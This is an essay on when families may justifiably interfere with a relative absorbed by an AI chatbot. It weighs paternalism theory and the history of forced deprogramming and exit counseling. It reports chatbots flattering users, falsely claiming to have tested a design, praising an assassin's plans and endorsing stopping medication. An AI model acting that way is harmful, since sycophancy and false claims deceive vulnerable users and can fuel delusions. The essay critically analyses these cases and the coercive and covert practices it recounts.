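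The complaint would also apply to much of ordinary life. Advertisers flatter people for money. Churches tell their members that they matter to the creator of the universe, and ask for their time and part of their income. People in love sleep badly, neglect their friends and believe praise from someone with a stake in the relationship. If flattery and passion were enough to justify interference, relatives could justifiably interfere in most marriages. Feinberg accepts that powerful passions make choices less voluntary, but he would probably still protect a neurotic man's choice of a wife who will make him miserable.

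Whether interference is justified depends on how the chatbot's influence has affected the person. If a chatbot falsely says that it has tested a man's design, he is acting on false information, just as he would be if a salesman had lied to him. If he has repeatedly tried and failed to stop using the chatbot, his use has become partly compulsive. But someone who knows that the chatbot tends to agree with everyone, enjoys it anyway and could stop is making a choice much like the ones other people make.

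*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging. Manipulation often works because its target doesn't notice it, so explaining how chatbots come to flatter people can weaken the effect. Mill defended warning labels on poisons because he thought no buyer could wish not to know what was in the bottle. A relative who explains chatbot flattery gives a similar warning. Mill also thought it was justified to restrict liquor sellers because they stood to gain from drunkenness. By the same reasoning, chatbots' flattery is a better reason to regulate the companies that make them than to override their users' choices.

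Some people hear the explanation and carry on as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, a soft paternalist would use force to hold back the walker at Mill's bridge if he spoke only Japanese and nobody could warn him. A family may feel that a delusional relative is equally unreachable. This thought is dangerous because it can lead them to treat every disagreement as proof of incapacity, as deprogrammers did when they claimed that members of religious groups had been brainwashed. Someone who understands a warning and rejects it is different from a walker who cannot understand it, so the family needs evidence besides the disagreement itself. Their relative might not have slept, for example, or might be unable to restate the objection fairly or name anything that would change his mind.

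Judging religious beliefs requires particular care. The encyclopedia's entry on capacity distinguishes a Christian Scientist who refuses treatment because of a doctrine from a patient who has lost touch with reality, though both reject what the doctor says. A belief formed with a chatbot is not an illness merely because only one person holds it.

Arneson thinks soft paternalism puts too much weight on voluntariness, and he describes two opposing objections to it. A strict defender of liberty could point out that countries have a right to run their affairs on the basis of delusions, and ask why people should not have the same right. A hard paternalist could argue that what ultimately matters is how well someone's life goes. Arneson says that refusing on principle to interfere is fanaticism when the good at stake is enormous and the intrusion is slight.

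For families, his argument is convincing when the intrusion is slight, such as keeping a reckless man's car keys until morning. It does much less to justify controlling an adult's phone for months, because that intrusion is large and rests on the relatives' own idea of a good life, which the person may reject.

### Thinking with other people

The argument so far has assumed that a person's choices are their own unless something interferes with them. Philosophers who hold a relational view of autonomy object that nobody learns to judge, or keeps judging well, without other people. George Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* describes friends as continually shaping one another's attitudes and habits, and cites the view that friendship partly consists in being willing to let a friend direct and interpret you. Depending on someone else's judgement is therefore no sign that a person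 has lost their autonomy, so a family needs a further reason to object to someone's dependence on a chatbot.

Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, applies a similar idea to delusions. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into notebooks, phones and conversations. A long-married couple, for example, may remember a holiday together, each supplying details and correcting the other. Osler argues that a user and a chatbot can sustain a delusion between them in the same way. The chatbot stores and develops the ideas, as a notebook might, but the user also experiences it as someone who agrees.

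Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion, "Sarai", that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and later told him he was well trained. Clinicians judged that Chail was psychotic and hearing voices. Stopping him did not have to be justified as paternalism, because he was about to harm someone else.

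Osler's account is an interpretation, and a critic could say the chatbot merely causes or encourages a delusion that exists only in the user's mind. The ethical conclusions are much the same either way. A belief does not stop being a person's own because someone else helped to form it, as when couples build false memories together. But relatives still have good reason to stay in the conversation, because people test what is real partly by checking it with others. Osler gives the example of hearing a ringing noise and asking a partner whether they hear it too.

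The account also suggests why taking a chatbot away can feel like an assault. If the person has been using it to remember and plan, they lose part of how they think, much as a forgetful man would if someone took his notebook. Taking the chatbot away may still be right, but it is more serious than taking away a television.

### Whether the measure will help

Families often assume a measure will help because doing something feels better than waiting, but interference can also do harm. According to the encyclopedia's entry on capacity, forced treatment may not work if the patient won't cooperate, and it can destroy trust the patient will need later. A husband whose wife has cut off his access to the chatbot may borrow a phone and stop telling her anything.

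Families rarely have proof that any measure works, and waiting for proof is also a decision. The lack of proof favours steps they can reverse. Families also cannot rely on the hope that the person will thank them later. Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, later gratitude does not make an interference any less paternalistic, because the test is the quality of the person's choice when they made it.

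The requirement to use the least restrictive option covers only measures likely to prevent the harm, so family and friends don't have to spend days trying gentle measures one at a time in an emergency. If someone has a plan for suicide tonight, an invitation to lunch tomorrow would come too late. Feinberg thinks that others should always presume a wish to die is nonvoluntary until shown otherwise, which allows them to intervene first and find out afterwards whether the wish is voluntary.

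### What family ties add

A stranger would be wrong to hide someone's cigarettes, but Tsai argues that a friend who did so might be acting acceptably, even admirably. He doesn't think the difference is just that friends know more, since a stranger could in principle learn the same facts, or that people have tacitly consented to their friends' interference.

Tsai attributes this to the trust, shared history and joint projects that partly make up close relationships. People let their friends see their weaknesses, so a friend who acts on that knowledge is not necessarily being insulting. A couple raising children share a project, so each has a reason to act if the other's behaviour puts it at risk. Such ties can make helping a duty, and someone who noticed a close friend was in danger and did nothing would be failing as a friend.

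The best objection is that closeness can make paternalism worse. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that state paternalism has one advantage over paternalism between individuals, because a general law singles nobody out. A seat-belt law applies to all drivers, but a brother who takes his sister's phone from her hand has judged her personally. Tsai himself accepts that a grown child may experience a parent's loving help as a threat to their independence, and that one-sided help can make two people less equal.

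Tsai's argument bases a relative's standing to interfere on trust and a shared life, so it offers little support to an estranged father. It also weakens as the person becomes more absorbed. If a man now confides in a chatbot instead of his wife, she may have lost some of the trust that once made her interference acceptable, even though she now has more reason to worry.

Relatives also have their own interests. A daughter may expect to inherit the money her father is spending, and a husband may want his wife's attention back. These concerns are legitimate, but they are bad evidence of what the other person needs. Saying "I am frightened about our savings" is more honest than presenting that fear as concern for the other person's health. Before relatives override someone's choices, a person with nothing to gain should review their reasons. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of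 Paternalism*, argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy for wrongly violating someone's autonomy. A loving relative may therefore be less to blame for a wrongful intervention, but the intervention is still unjustified.

### Can persuasion be disrespectful?

Mill allows anyone to argue with another person about that person's choices, but giving people reasons does not always respect them. *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai, 2014) argues that it can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the person's ability to weigh the evidence, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to decide. If a mother sends her son an article about AI delusions every morning, he may be right to feel insulted, even though she is only giving him reasons.

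Some philosophers agree that persuasion can be wrong but disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, if the son tells his mother to stop, it is wrong for her to continue. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) also conclude that persuasion can wrong someone, but they hold that stronger reasons can outweigh that wrong.

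Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. Daniel Galley's *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), which is about moral disagreements, starts from the premise that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising them as rational. A family that humours a relative because it has privately decided he can't be reasoned with shows at least as much distrust as one that argues with him.

Relatives can therefore still speak up, but Tsai's warning should guide how they argue. He thinks the relationship matters too, since friends expect advice from one another and a near-stranger's advice can be an intrusion. A relative can say once, plainly, what worries them and why, ask what the person thinks, and accept that the person may not be persuaded. Repeating the same argument every day adds pressure without giving a new reason. If serious harm is close, preventing it matters more than avoiding the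 insult.

### The measures in order

The table arranges the main measures from the least restrictive to the most. The demands in the right-hand column grow with the restriction.

| Measure | What it costs the person | What it takes to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering company: meals, walks, visits | Almost nothing | Goodwill |
| Asking questions, giving information, arguing | Possible insult; some peace and quiet | A real concern, and a readiness to stop |
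| Limits the person agrees to, such as no chatbot after midnight | A little freedom, which they can take back | Their informed agreement |
| Withdrawing one's own help, such as refusing to lend money | Support they may have relied on | The outsider's right over their own time and money |
| Reading chats or telling others without permission | Privacy and trust | Likely serious harm that open questions cannot reveal or prevent |
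| Blocking access, or taking a phone or money | Control over their own life, and perhaps their main source of support | All five premises, for a limited time |
| Physical restraint or legal compulsion, including detention in hospital | Liberty | Immediate danger for brief restraint; legal authority for anything longer |

Two measures on the same row can differ greatly in seriousness, because it also matters how long a measure lasts and whether the person can undo it. Holding someone's arm for ten seconds at the edge of a railway platform restricts them completely, but it is much less serious than reading their messages for a year.

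Secret interference is also harder to justify than open interference. LSE's *Identity Threat* describes a case in which Tina wants to stop Ursula from enrolling at Middling, a college. Ursula has some reason to resent Tina for making it harder to enroll, more reason if Tina makes the college look worse than Ursula would otherwise have thought, and the most reason if Tina keeps her from considering it at all. By this reasoning, a son who openly refuses to pay for his mother's chatbot wrongs her less than one who tells her that the company has closed. After the lie, she could still use the chatbot, but she doesn't know that she has the choice.

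### The widower, the engineer and the woman off her medicine

The argument for overriding the choice of the widower with a chatbot girlfriend fails because no serious harm is likely. Feinberg thinks that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless they are dangerous. He gives the example of a drunk man walking home along a safe road, whom nobody has any business stopping. On this view, the widower's daughter couldn't justify interfering just by arguing that the chatbot's flattery has clouded her father's judgement.

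She may still visit more often and tell him that the relationship makes her uneasy. She should ask herself whether she is worried about him or upset on her late mother's behalf. If she keeps sending him stories about lonely old men, she will be doing what Tsai describes, treating him as someone who can't look after himself when he evidently can.

The engineer who believes he has discovered a new source of energy is losing sleep and may lose his job, so serious harm is likely. His choices also look not fully voluntary, because he is tired and excited and is relying on a chatbot for a technical claim that other people could check. But his wife does not know whether he is ill, deceived or just stubborn.

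Feinberg allows temporary intervention, which fits this uncertainty. She can ask him to put off anything irreversible, such as resigning or spending savings, until he has slept and a competent colleague has read the work. If he refuses, she can protect her share of their money, because that concerns her as much as him. Secretly disabling the internet would be harder to defend while he might still agree to wait or to see a doctor. If his condition becomes an emergency, she can call for help without his agreement.

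Suppose instead that he rests, hears the colleague's objections, explains them accurately and decides to spend a year on the project anyway. His choice might be foolish, but it is now voluntary enough to be his own. His wife may object to its effect on the household or leave him, but she may not take charge of him for his own good.

The woman who stopped her medicine after a chatbot agreed that she didn't need it is the hardest case, because she may have the right to stop even if stopping is dangerous. If she stopped because the chatbot told her something false, she is like the Roe who thinks the drug is safe, and the least restrictive remedy is accurate information. Her sister can offer to call the pharmacist or the prescriber with her that day. If the woman knows what may happen and prefers the risk to the side effects, her sister can argue and offer help but cannot ethically slip the tablets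 into her food.

If the woman believes that the pills were suppressing a special gift, she may understand the warnings without appreciating that they apply to her. In one of the reviews covered by Calcedo-Barba and colleagues, psychotic patients with poor insight into their illness were very likely to lack capacity, while those with adequate insight generally had it. That gives her sister a reason to ask for a clinical assessment, but not to carry one out herself. It would also matter if the woman had said, while she was well, what she wanted others to do in a crisis.

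Clinicians would then face a dispute that philosophers have not settled. Some hold that refusing a safe, life-saving treatment should require greater decision-making ability than accepting it, because a mistaken refusal does more harm. Critics answer that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes. The encyclopedia's entry on capacity gives the example of a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether she is making breakfast or taking an entrance test for chef school, but the people who depend on the result may reasonably want better odds when failure would matter more. That reasoning supports an urgent assessment when the drug is insulin, even if the woman sounds lucid, and leaving her alone when it is a hay fever tablet.

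## What forced deprogramming did and why it was abandoned

Deprogramming was an attempt, often by force, to make adults give up beliefs that their families thought they had not freely chosen. From the early 1970s, American parents paid people to make their grown children renounce high-demand groups, which critics call cults. These groups ask for extensive control over members' time, beliefs and relationships. Common targets were members of the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God.

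Almost everyone who wrote about deprogramming took a side. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) notes that scholars who say "cult" tend to be critical of the groups, while those who say "new religious movement" tend to view them favourably. The fullest history, *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002), is by a sociologist critical of cults and a former deprogrammer. *Deprogramming Members of Religious Sects* (LeMoult, 1978), which is much more hostile to deprogramming, is by a lawyer who had repeatedly pressed the FBI to act against deprogrammers. The most trustworthy details are often those that count against the writer's own side.

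### Ted Patrick's method

Ted Patrick was a community relations official in California when Ronald Reagan was governor. He began looking into the new religious groups after members of the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew, and he coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971. Patrick, who had no professional training in psychology, believed that the groups had "programmed" their members and that only force could break their hold.

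In a typical forced case, hired men seized the member, sometimes with a parent present, and drove to a house or motel. They held the member there for days or occasionally weeks and argued until the member renounced the group. Some people then went to a rehabilitation centre with others who had just left. As Dubrow-Eichel reports in *Deprogramming* (1990), Patrick's associate Sylvia Buford divided the argument into five stages:

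1. Discredit the group's leader.
2. Point out contradictions between what the group teaches and what it does.
3. Reach the breaking point, when the member starts to listen.
4. Let the member voice complaints about the group.
5. Wait for the member to identify with the deprogrammers and become an opponent of the group.

Patrick described his own violence in a book that LeMoult quotes at length. Four relatives held down a 20-year-old Hare Krishna devotee while Patrick cut off the tuft of hair the man wore for religious reasons. The man smashed ornaments and tried to escape. Patrick slammed him against a wall, threatened to hit him and tore up a picture of his spiritual leader. Patrick wrote that the man gave in within an hour and that "the Krishnas are easy". He also admitted limiting captives' sleep and using Mace, a chemical spray, on people who got in his way.

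Opponents also invented abuses. In 1976 and 1977, a nine-page manual dedicated to Patrick circulated in several countries. It told deprogrammers to withhold food, strip their captives and have sex with them. Kent and Szimhart describe evidence that Scientology forged it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) believed the manual was factual. It appeared in a booklet for the ACLU's conference on deprogramming, a month before the ACLU condemned the practice. An Australian psychologist also treated it as genuine in an academic article.

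### One deprogramming, observed

Kent and Szimhart say that many deprogrammings involved little coercion and no violence, but nobody surveyed them to find out how many. The closest observation is a single-case study by Dubrow-Eichel, a psychologist who counselled former members and had worked alongside deprogrammers. In April 1984, he watched and taped a team deprogramming "Ken", a 22-year-old who had been a full-time Hare Krishna devotee for three years.

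Ken's mother had hired the team. They pulled up as he was leaving his aunt's house, and he twice refused to get into the car. Four men then got out, and he got in. Dubrow-Eichel was not there and relied on the team's account of the seizure.

The team took Ken to a house in a Philadelphia suburb and told him he could return to his temple after a week if he still believed in it. He agreed to stay and listen for at least that day. From then on, the team mostly talked with him, asking which temples he had visited, reading him reports of crimes by the movement and comparing its teachings with its leaders' conduct. Greg, a former devotee from a similar background, talked about his own experience. The team leader never smoked in front of Ken, out of respect for his beliefs.

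Ken renounced the movement on the second evening. Dubrow-Eichel heard surprisingly little open disagreement and few commands, and he thought trust mattered as much as information. The Hare Krishnas had taught Ken to hate deprogrammers, but he found it hard not to like these. He did not rejoin the movement, and he spent about a year helping with other deprogrammings, which fits Buford's last stage.

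This account corrects the picture of deprogramming as days of continuous bullying, but it does not show that Ken was free to leave. A man sat guard outside the bedroom, and Ken had agreed to stay only after four men came for him. Dubrow-Eichel suggests that the deprogramming had arguably become voluntary by then. But people who agree to something while being held may do so only because they see no better option.

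The seizure may also have been unnecessary. Ken told the team he already had doubts and was thinking of moving out of the temple. The team suspected he was saying this to get away, but he might have agreed to talk if invited. Other deprogrammings may have gone very differently. Ken's team gave him a time limit, while other deprogrammers told their captives it would take as long as it took.

### The dispute over brainwashing

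Defenders of deprogramming argued that force restored members' freedom. Anthony's *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* describes the most developed legal version of this argument, by the law professor Richard Delgado. Delgado argued that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, so the constitution does not protect a religious choice that a group produced by brainwashing. He proposed letting courts order 30 days of confinement for deprogramming after a hearing at which the member need not be represented.

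This was an argument for soft paternalism. It depended on showing that members had lost the ability to choose, and the evidence for that was weak. The idea of brainwashing came largely from studies of prisoners in the Korean War and of Chinese re-education programmes, where captors could control food, sleep and movement. But most of the new groups recruited by persuasion, manipulation or deception, without physical force.

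Anthony also objects to Delgado's sources. They included popular journalism, state committee testimony that was often unsworn, and an article by a doctor whose Hare Krishna son had been kidnapped twice by deprogrammers. Very few came from reputable social science journals. Anthony opposed the anti-cult movement and was promoting a rival form of counselling, but anyone can check this complaint against Delgado's footnotes.

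Many members also left without help. The sociologist James Beckford found that about three-quarters of British recruits to the Unification Church left within a year. They tended to leave because of exhaustion, poor living conditions or resentment of the leaders, and often decided suddenly after a chance conversation or feeling homesick. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left one of three groups. Only 9% felt "duped" or "brainwashed", while 67% felt "wiser for the experience". Wright recruited them through posters and newspaper advertisements, so they may not be typical either.

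A high dropout rate does not prove that every member could leave easily, and some groups did deceive recruits. Some recruiters for the Unification Church used another organisation's name and did not mention the church until a recruit had been with them for some time. False information makes the choice to join less voluntary, as it did for the choice of Feinberg's patient who thought a harmful drug was safe. But telling recruits the truth remedies the deception. It is much harder to justify confining a woman who has belonged to a church for four years and knows which church it is.

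Some sociologists looked for other reasons why the brainwashing theory was popular. Robbins's *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"* treats the theory as an ideology that obscured other conflicts between the movements and established institutions. Shupe and colleagues drew much of their information for *Deprogramming: The New Exorcism* from the anti-cult movement's literature and interviews with its leaders. They compare deprogramming to casting out a demon, but the comparison cannot show whether any particular member had been coerced.

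Critics also accused deprogrammers of coercive persuasion, the same thing deprogrammers accused cults of. One sociologist interviewed 17 people who had been deprogrammed and concluded that the critics were right. Deprogrammers answered that they only challenged existing beliefs and did not supply new ones. Dubrow-Eichel, though sympathetic to them, concedes that they often had a major new belief to teach, that cults use mind control.

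That concession makes it harder to interpret what former members said afterwards. Many deprogrammed people were grateful and said the group had controlled their minds. They may have been describing their experience accurately, but they may also have been repeating an explanation their deprogrammers had taught them.

### How often it worked

Deprogrammers and exit counselors claimed success rates of 75% to 85%, but surveys found lower ones. Michael Langone, a psychologist who worked for a cult-critical organisation, surveyed 94 parents through a periodical for people worried about cults. They reported 62 forced deprogrammings, and in 23 of these (37%) the person went back to the group, though 6 of the 23 later left. Langone also considered other estimates and concluded that, on average, the person went back after a quarter to a third of forced attempts.

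The parents who answered were not a random sample. Those with a dramatic success or a painful failure had the most reason to reply, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The survey also had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of the 39 people who did not go back would have left anyway.

The most favourable evidence came from Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, whose earlier book had described sudden personality changes in cult members. They surveyed more than 400 former members of 48 groups, 71% of whom had been deprogrammed. The deprogrammed members said they had needed an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many long-term effects. According to Kent and Szimhart, parents took these results as scientific proof that deprogramming worked, even when it involved some force.

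The survey could not show this, because it included only former members and so missed anyone still in the group after a failed deprogramming. The two sets of former members may also have differed in other ways. The deprogrammed ones had families willing to pay for help, and many probably had more support afterwards. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of force, since only about 40% reported an abduction and the deprogrammed group included people who had taken part voluntarily.

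*Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979) reports psychiatric interviews and tests with 50 current and former members. Some were members who feared deprogramming, some had returned to their group after it, and the rest had left with or without it. The researchers, Ungerleider and Wellisch, found no evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense.

All 50 participants had contacted Ungerleider and Wellisch about deprogramming, so the study left out people who had never thought about it or did not want to discuss it. Members who feared abduction also had a reason to appear well. Dubrow-Eichel counts both researchers among the defenders of the new religions. Their finding is evidence against treating members in general as too ill to make decisions, but people can be legally sane and still be deceived or under severe pressure.

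The surveys suggest that forced deprogramming often ended with the person leaving the group, but they are not good evidence that force was the reason, because nobody compared similar members who had and had not been seized. Kent and Szimhart cite the sociologist David Bromley's finding that deprogrammers of Unification Church members gradually discovered that gentler methods often worked just as well. Gentler methods also did less damage to the family when they failed.

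### From court orders to lawsuits

From 1975 to 1977, American judges commonly granted temporary conservatorships to parents whose adult children had joined new religions. A conservatorship is a court order that gives one person control over another's affairs, usually because the other person cannot manage them alone. Kent and Szimhart report that one foundation in Tucson, Arizona, used such orders to take more than 70 young people out of various groups in little more than a year.

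A California appeal court ruled against the practice in *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977). After more than two weeks of testimony, a lower court had given parents temporary control of five Unification Church members, all over 21. The parents' psychiatrist, who had interviewed each member for little more than an hour, reported poor memory, short attention and a "child-like inappropriate smile". He admitted that one of them, Barbara Underwood, had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. Experts for the members tested them and found nothing wrong.

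The law allowed a conservatorship for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The appeal court found this wording too vague to apply to beliefs, since advertising and salesmanship expose everyone to such people. It also found that the members could feed, clothe and house themselves, and that the orders violated their religious freedom. Sims wrote for the court that if brainwashing had made someone ill, the family would have to use mental health law, with its protections for the patient, because to do less "is to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

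Someone absorbed by a chatbot might not be able to claim religious freedom, but the court's other two reasons do not depend on religion. Many people who believe strange things can still look after themselves, and almost anyone is open to flattery.

After *Katz*, judges elsewhere became more cautious, although a Montana judge granted parents control of their 34-year-old daughter as late as 1980. Legislators in several states proposed laws to permit conservatorships or deprogramming, but the bills repeatedly failed.

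Parents who acted without a court order relied on the necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law to prevent something worse. Christian Research Journal (1993) gives the example of running a red light to get a bleeding person to hospital. The article, by cult critics who did not endorse forced deprogramming, argues that the case for it depends on imminent danger to life and there being no less restrictive option. Parents could rarely show either, but juries often sympathised with them.

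| Year | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | New York tried Patrick for unlawful imprisonment | Acquittal |
| 1974 | Federal prosecutors tried Patrick for kidnapping | Acquittal; the judge held that the parents' actions were justified and that Patrick, as their agent, shared their defence |
| 1976 | Wendy Helander, a Unification Church member, sued Patrick | Patrick had to pay her $5,000 |
| 1988 | Denver prosecutors tried two deprogrammers for kidnapping | Acquittal |
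| 1993 | Idaho prosecutors tried Szimhart over a failed deprogramming | Acquittal |

An acquittal didn't make the practice legal, and the next jury might decide differently. Failed deprogrammings were especially risky because the groups encouraged returning members to sue. Some deprogrammers stopped using force for ethical reasons, while others were entering professions that would not allow it. They moved towards exit counseling, in which the member can leave at any time.

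The decisive lawsuit followed the failed deprogramming of Jason Scott in January 1991. Kent and Szimhart relate that his mother got the name of a deprogrammer, Rick Ross, from a contact person for the Cult Awareness Network, the main American organisation for worried families. Ross had already worked successfully with her two younger children, who were minors, but Scott was an adult. Ross escaped criminal conviction, but Scott then sued him, his team and the network, with help from the law firm of a prominent Scientologist, and won. The judgment forced the network into bankruptcy.

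Since 1988 the network had banned its officers and staff from taking part in forced deprogramming. Kent and Szimhart argue that the contact person was not acting for the network when she gave the mother Ross's name, but the jury disagreed. They are not neutral about the case, but their view that it almost certainly ended illegal deprogramming in North America is plausible. Families also lost an organisation that had offered much more than referrals.

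In 1988, the California Supreme Court let former members sue the Unification Church over its recruiting methods but not its beliefs, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. In another case, a jury had awarded $32.5 million to Robin George and her mother, who accused the Hare Krishnas of brainwashing Robin. An appeal court rejected the brainwashing claim in 1989 because the two women had not shown that the group physically restrained her, according to the *Times* report *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*.

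### Certainty, force and failed attempts

Deprogrammers believed that group members had been programmed, which made it difficult for them to discover when they were wrong. They took members' defense of their beliefs as a sign of how thoroughly the group controlled them, and suspected that members who expressed doubts were faking. Galen Kelly, a deprogrammer, claimed an 85% success rate, but he once abducted the wrong woman.

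Belief in programming could also lead people to overlook an illness. Six months before Ken's case, the same team leader began deprogramming another devotee, "Barry", who seemed to be psychotic. The team called in Dubrow-Eichel, stopped the deprogramming and tried to persuade Barry's parents that he needed hospital treatment. They deserve credit for changing their minds, but they had already started deprogramming a man who was ill. A family that is certain a chatbot has "brainwashed" someone could overlook mania in the same way.

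Force also makes it hard to know what a person believes. LeMoult quotes a young man who decided during his deprogramming to pretend he had changed his mind so he could escape. The next morning, under pressure to inform on another member of his church, he thrust his arms through a window and cut one badly. He later made peace with his captors and testified against his former associates. In *Katz*, three of the five members dropped their case after the judge placed them in their parents' control. The lawyers could not find out whether Underwood had done so freely.

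When an attempt failed, the person often went back to the group more committed than before. The groups had told members to expect persecution, and the deprogramming seemed to confirm the warning. Those who escaped felt that they had won a battle. These descriptions come from observers, and nobody measured commitment before and after. The stronger commitment did not always last, since 6 of the 23 people in Langone's survey who returned to their groups eventually left. A failed attempt could also end all contact between parents and their child.

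The same thing could happen with a delusional spiral. A chatbot may have told the user that other people want to suppress a discovery, as one did in a case that Moore and colleagues studied. If a brother then grabs the user's phone, he appears to confirm the warning. Unlike a returning cult member, the user has no congregation waiting to celebrate the escape. But a chatbot is much easier to go back to than a temple, so the brother would have to keep using force indefinitely.

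## Exit counseling and how far it fits chatbot users

In exit counseling, a family arranges several days of talks in which a counselor gives a member of a high-demand group information that the group has not provided. The long conversations resemble those of deprogramming, but the person is free to leave. Exit counseling is the closest precedent for a planned family conversation about a belief someone has formed with a chatbot.

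### From the first call to aftercare

A parent or spouse usually makes the first call to an exit counselor. The counselor asks how the person has changed since joining the group, because destructive change is the family's ethical justification for stepping in. Kent and Szimhart report that counseling goes no further if nobody can show that the group is harming the person. Counselors also turn some families away. Consultants who helped write the field's code of ethics give the example of parents whose real complaint is that their son has stopped attending church or plans to marry someone of another race.

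Next, the counselor studies the group's internal documents, along with books, videos and news reports, and learns its private language. A former member often joins the team to answer questions about the leader and to show by example that people can leave unharmed.

Relatives then have to learn how to talk to the person. *Coping With Cult Involvement* (Bardin, 2002) includes forms for families to record the changes they have seen, what the person was like before and what they know about the group. The consultants hold two or three days of formal preparation to watch how relatives behave under pressure and decide who should speak. Patrick Ryan and Joseph Kelly, veteran counselors in Philadelphia, tell families to find 50 things they can appreciate about the group before they criticise it (Neves, 2025, *How do the pros get someone to leave a cult?*). Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former cult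 member, told Neves that 50 seemed a bit extreme but agreed that harsh words push the member away.

The advice to preserve the relationship can be hard to follow. Ryan and Kelly once urged a man not to testify against a cult leader who had allegedly raped the man's niece. He testified anyway, and she did not contact the family again for almost 30 years. But his testimony may have protected other people, so preserving the relationship cannot always come first.

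When the relatives are ready, they ask the member to meet the counselor. The talks may last three or four days. The counselor presents the member's involvement as a problem for the whole family and asks for help in reviewing information about it. Members are often defensive at first, then ask questions and voice doubts they had suppressed. Rick Ross, the deprogrammer whom Jason Scott sued, later gave up force and described his voluntary method in a talk that appears in CultNews' *Schenzhen International Symposium on Cultic Studies 2010* (2010). He said that one of the relatives' main tasks was to keep the member from leaving, because members wouldn't stay for a stranger.

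Members who leave the group may spend one to three weeks at a rehabilitation centre and have follow-up talks. Some waver for a while between their old life and their new one. In *Cults in our Midst*, Singer and Lalich say people generally take six to 24 months to function at the level their history and talents would suggest.

Langone and Martin, who both supported exit counseling, compared it with deprogramming in the Christian Research Journal in 1993. They estimated, without a survey, that exit counseling typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 for three to five days, including expenses, while deprogramming cost $10,000 or more, mainly because of the security team. They also judged that exit counseling carried much smaller risks of a lawsuit or a permanent break with the member, but required more work from relatives, who needed a respectful relationship with the member before the talks could begin.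 Ryan and Kelly now charge $2,500 for an assessment and $250 an hour after that, so another 40 hours would bring the bill to $12,500.

### Codes of ethics and the disputes behind them

In 1980, a group of former Unification Church members who had become deprogrammers circulated a letter asking what standards they should follow. Meetings later in the decade produced no agreement, partly because some people who still used force also called themselves exit counselors. Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues published a code in *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants* (1996), and Ross published a rival one in *Abusive Controlling Relationships* (1999).

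| Issue | 1996 code | Ross's code |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | The counselor must stop at once if anyone prevents the person from leaving, unless the law permits it | The same |
| Deception | No explicit ban, but the counselor must explain the purpose and goals by the time the relationship begins | The counselor may not mislead a client about the counselor's role or the purpose of the work |
| Hypnosis and similar techniques | Only with the client's fully informed consent | Never |
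| Fees | A written schedule that takes account of the family's means; no payments for referrals | A signed agreement, with the same two conditions |
| Paid preparation | No specific limit | Only after the family has set a date |

Both codes are voluntary, and Ross's sets out only the standards he follows. Kent and Szimhart point out that the 1996 code contains no instruction for counselors to call the police if they discover that a family has confined someone.

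The codes leave open whether a surprise meeting is compatible with consent. Some members agree in advance to see a counselor, while others learn of the meeting only shortly before the counselor arrives. A covert counselor conceals the purpose altogether. For example, Ryan and Kelly met one cult member as "family mediators" who happened to be in town, then left a book behind so they would have a reason to return.

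In another case, a wife had given thousands of dollars to an Eastern religious group. Ryan and Kelly arranged for a priest to befriend her husband and planned a tour of the parish that would take her past the library's books on Eastern religion. They worked on the case for five years before she left the group. She knew that her husband had consulted them but not that they had arranged the friendship.

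Kent and Szimhart argue that the member keeps control in all these cases because he or she can end the discussion at any time. But the man who chatted with his parents' friends couldn't refuse exit counseling because he didn't know he was receiving it. A covert meeting like his therefore can't become consensual. A surprise meeting can if the counselor immediately explains who he is, who is paying him and that the person may leave, although a room full of anxious relatives makes leaving hard.

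The counselor's loyalties can also conflict. The family hires and pays the counselor, but under both codes the member becomes the primary client once the intervention begins. The counselor must then respect the member's choices, including a choice to stay in the group. A counselor can avoid that duty by claiming that the intervention has not started. Ryan and Kelly, who wrote the 1996 code with two others, could say that they were only advising the husband when they sent him to the priest. The wife would then have had no protection during the years when others were deceiving her.

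Counselors also disagree about whether to offer only information. The consultants who wrote the 1996 code say their purpose is an informed choice, even if the family hopes for a departure. Steven Hassan, another former Unification Church member, thinks information alone is not enough. Freedom of Mind's *Cult Deprogramming vs. Strategic Interactive Approach* sets out his alternative, which distinguishes a member's "authentic identity" from a "cult identity" and tries to draw out the authentic one through many small, warm conversations. Hassan also counsels the whole family and looks for earlier problems, such as phobias or learning disorders, that may have made the member vulnerable.

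Attending to old problems and family relationships is sensible, but the theory of two identities is risky because relatives can dismiss anything they dislike as the cult identity talking. Deprogrammers explained away their captives' objections in the same way. A counselor who brings only critical books can also mislead by selection, like the truthful chatbot in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, so the member should be able to add the group's own best material.

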